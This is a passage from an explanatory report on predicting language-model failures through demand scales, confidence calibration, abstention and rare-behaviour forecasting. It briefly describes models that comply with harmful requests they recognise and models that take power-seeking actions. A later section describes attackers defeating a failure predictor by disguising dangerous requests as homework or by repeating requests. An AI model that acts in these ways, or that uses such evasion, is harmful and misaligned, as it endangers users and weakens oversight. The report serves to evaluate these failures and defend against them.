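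Repeated runs reveal scattered errors only after the model has attempted the task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to predict success from the task alone. They had GPT-4o follow written rules to score 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o's scores agreed closely with a consensus of five people. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

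A model can do well on one test of "reasoning" and badly on another because the tests demand different levels of ability. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, and the model got 90.5% of them right. On the hard part of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3%.

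Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 language models to estimate the model's chance of success on each question from the 18 demand scores and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The classifiers' average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate language models, was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were left out. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.69 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same estimate.

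An earlier version, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives results for each model. The table shows the demand-based classifier's AUROC for two ordinary models, then two reasoning models.

| Model | Its accuracy | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
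| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Reasoning models' failures were much harder to predict on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too few questions were difficult enough to challenge the strongest models. That may be true of o1, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is about as accurate as GPT-4o, and its failures were still much harder to predict. More scattered errors could explain a lower prediction score on familiar tasks, but not why that score fell further than GPT-4o's on new ones. The method needs testing on current models, since all of these are now old.

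Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is close to the two models' AUROC on familiar tasks, so it may be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were correct. If it is the share of correct predictions, the baseline for GPT-4o is 71%, the accuracy of always predicting success.

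The scales also measure what a model can do, but many safety failures depend on what it tends to do. For example, a model may recognise a harmful request and be able to refuse it, but comply anyway. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same scales in research on measuring such tendencies.

### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

The model itself can make a case prediction by saying how likely its answer is to be right. Its confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines two common measures. With $C$ for the stated confidence and $Z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are

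$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(Z=1 \mid C) - C|\,\big], \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared error over $N$ individual answers. Lower is better for both, but a model can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Take two imaginary models that are each right 90% of the time:

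| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Separates right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.09 | No |
| 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0.10 | 0.09 | Perfectly |

The second model is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a developer could catch all of them by checking every answer with a confidence below 97%. The first model's confidence scores predict its error rate exactly but don't show which answers are wrong. A developer deciding which answers to check therefore needs the AUROC as well as the calibration error.

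A reasoning model's stated confidence tends to be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that training with verifiable rewards leaves reasoning models systematically overconfident. Their stated confidence also clusters on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after training meant to improve calibration. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this happens because a language model learns how people express confidence, not how often its own answers are right. The paper adds that a model's assessment of its own answers gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, where developers need it most.

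Other training has worked better. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had been confident when wrong learned to express uncertainty instead, and its reasoning stayed as accurate. The researchers think the model already had the relevant information internally and the training helped it put that information into words. If so, the method would help less with errors that leave no internal sign of doubt.

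The timing of a model's confidence estimate also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether its answer is right. A system can use the earlier estimate to send a question elsewhere before using computation to reason about it. The later estimate can also reflect errors in the reasoning trace.

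### Abstaining or asking a person

If a system can predict which tasks will go wrong, it can abstain from them or hand them to a person. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a predictor flags 200 tasks that contain 70 of the failures. The model then handles the other 800 and fails on 30 of them, so its failure rate drops from 10% to 3.75%. Flagging 200 tasks at random would catch about 20 failures and leave the rate at 10%.

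People now have to do 200 tasks, including 130 that the model would have got right. If they make no mistakes, this is worthwhile when a failure costs more than 200/70, or about 2.9, times as much as having a person do a task. A mistake in a child's dose of medicine would easily meet that condition, but a bad film recommendation might not.

The predictor will probably do worse on unfamiliar tasks. If it flagged 200 tasks but caught only 40 of the 100 failures, 60 would remain among the 800 unflagged tasks, a rate of 7.5%. A developer who had measured a rate of 3.75% on familiar tasks would expect only half that many. People may also check unflagged answers less carefully, so the failures the predictor misses could be the most likely to go unnoticed.

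Models rarely abstain unless someone trains them to. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Suppose a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points. Answering then pays only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. It can follow that rule only if its confidence is calibrated, so such penalties don't remove the need for better confidence estimates.

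Handing a task over to a person can do harm if they take too long to respond, as in the ransomware case, so an agent also needs a safe temporary action to take while it waits.

### Attackers who search for unflagged cases

The 3.75% failure rate is an average over ordinary tasks, but an attacker is looking for one of the 30 failures that the predictor missed. Even by picking unflagged tasks at random, they would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one in 50 independent attempts. If that failure is systematic, the attacker can reuse it and raise the failure rate on their requests to 100%, and if it is scattered, they can repeat the request until the model fails again.

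A better predictor leaves fewer such cases, which slows the search, but the attacker still needs only one. The attacker may also be able to manipulate the predictor. For instance, a predictor that scores a task's demands from its wording might give a low score to a dangerous request disguised as simple homework. A developer therefore has to test the predictor and the model together against people who are trying to get past both, and record how many attempts they need, because the average failure rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to that number.

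### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Some failures occur in ordinary use but are so rare that they appear only after release. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean tests therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

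In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a smaller test by studying each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it will produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries rises. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a chance of about 1%, even though the model may never have given a dangerous answer during the test.

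Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power, and worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. Such a forecast gives a failure rate but doesn't identify which query will cause a failure. It should hold only while users' queries resemble those in the test. If a model for pharmacists becomes available to the public, for example, its developer will need to sample the new users' queries and redo the forecast.
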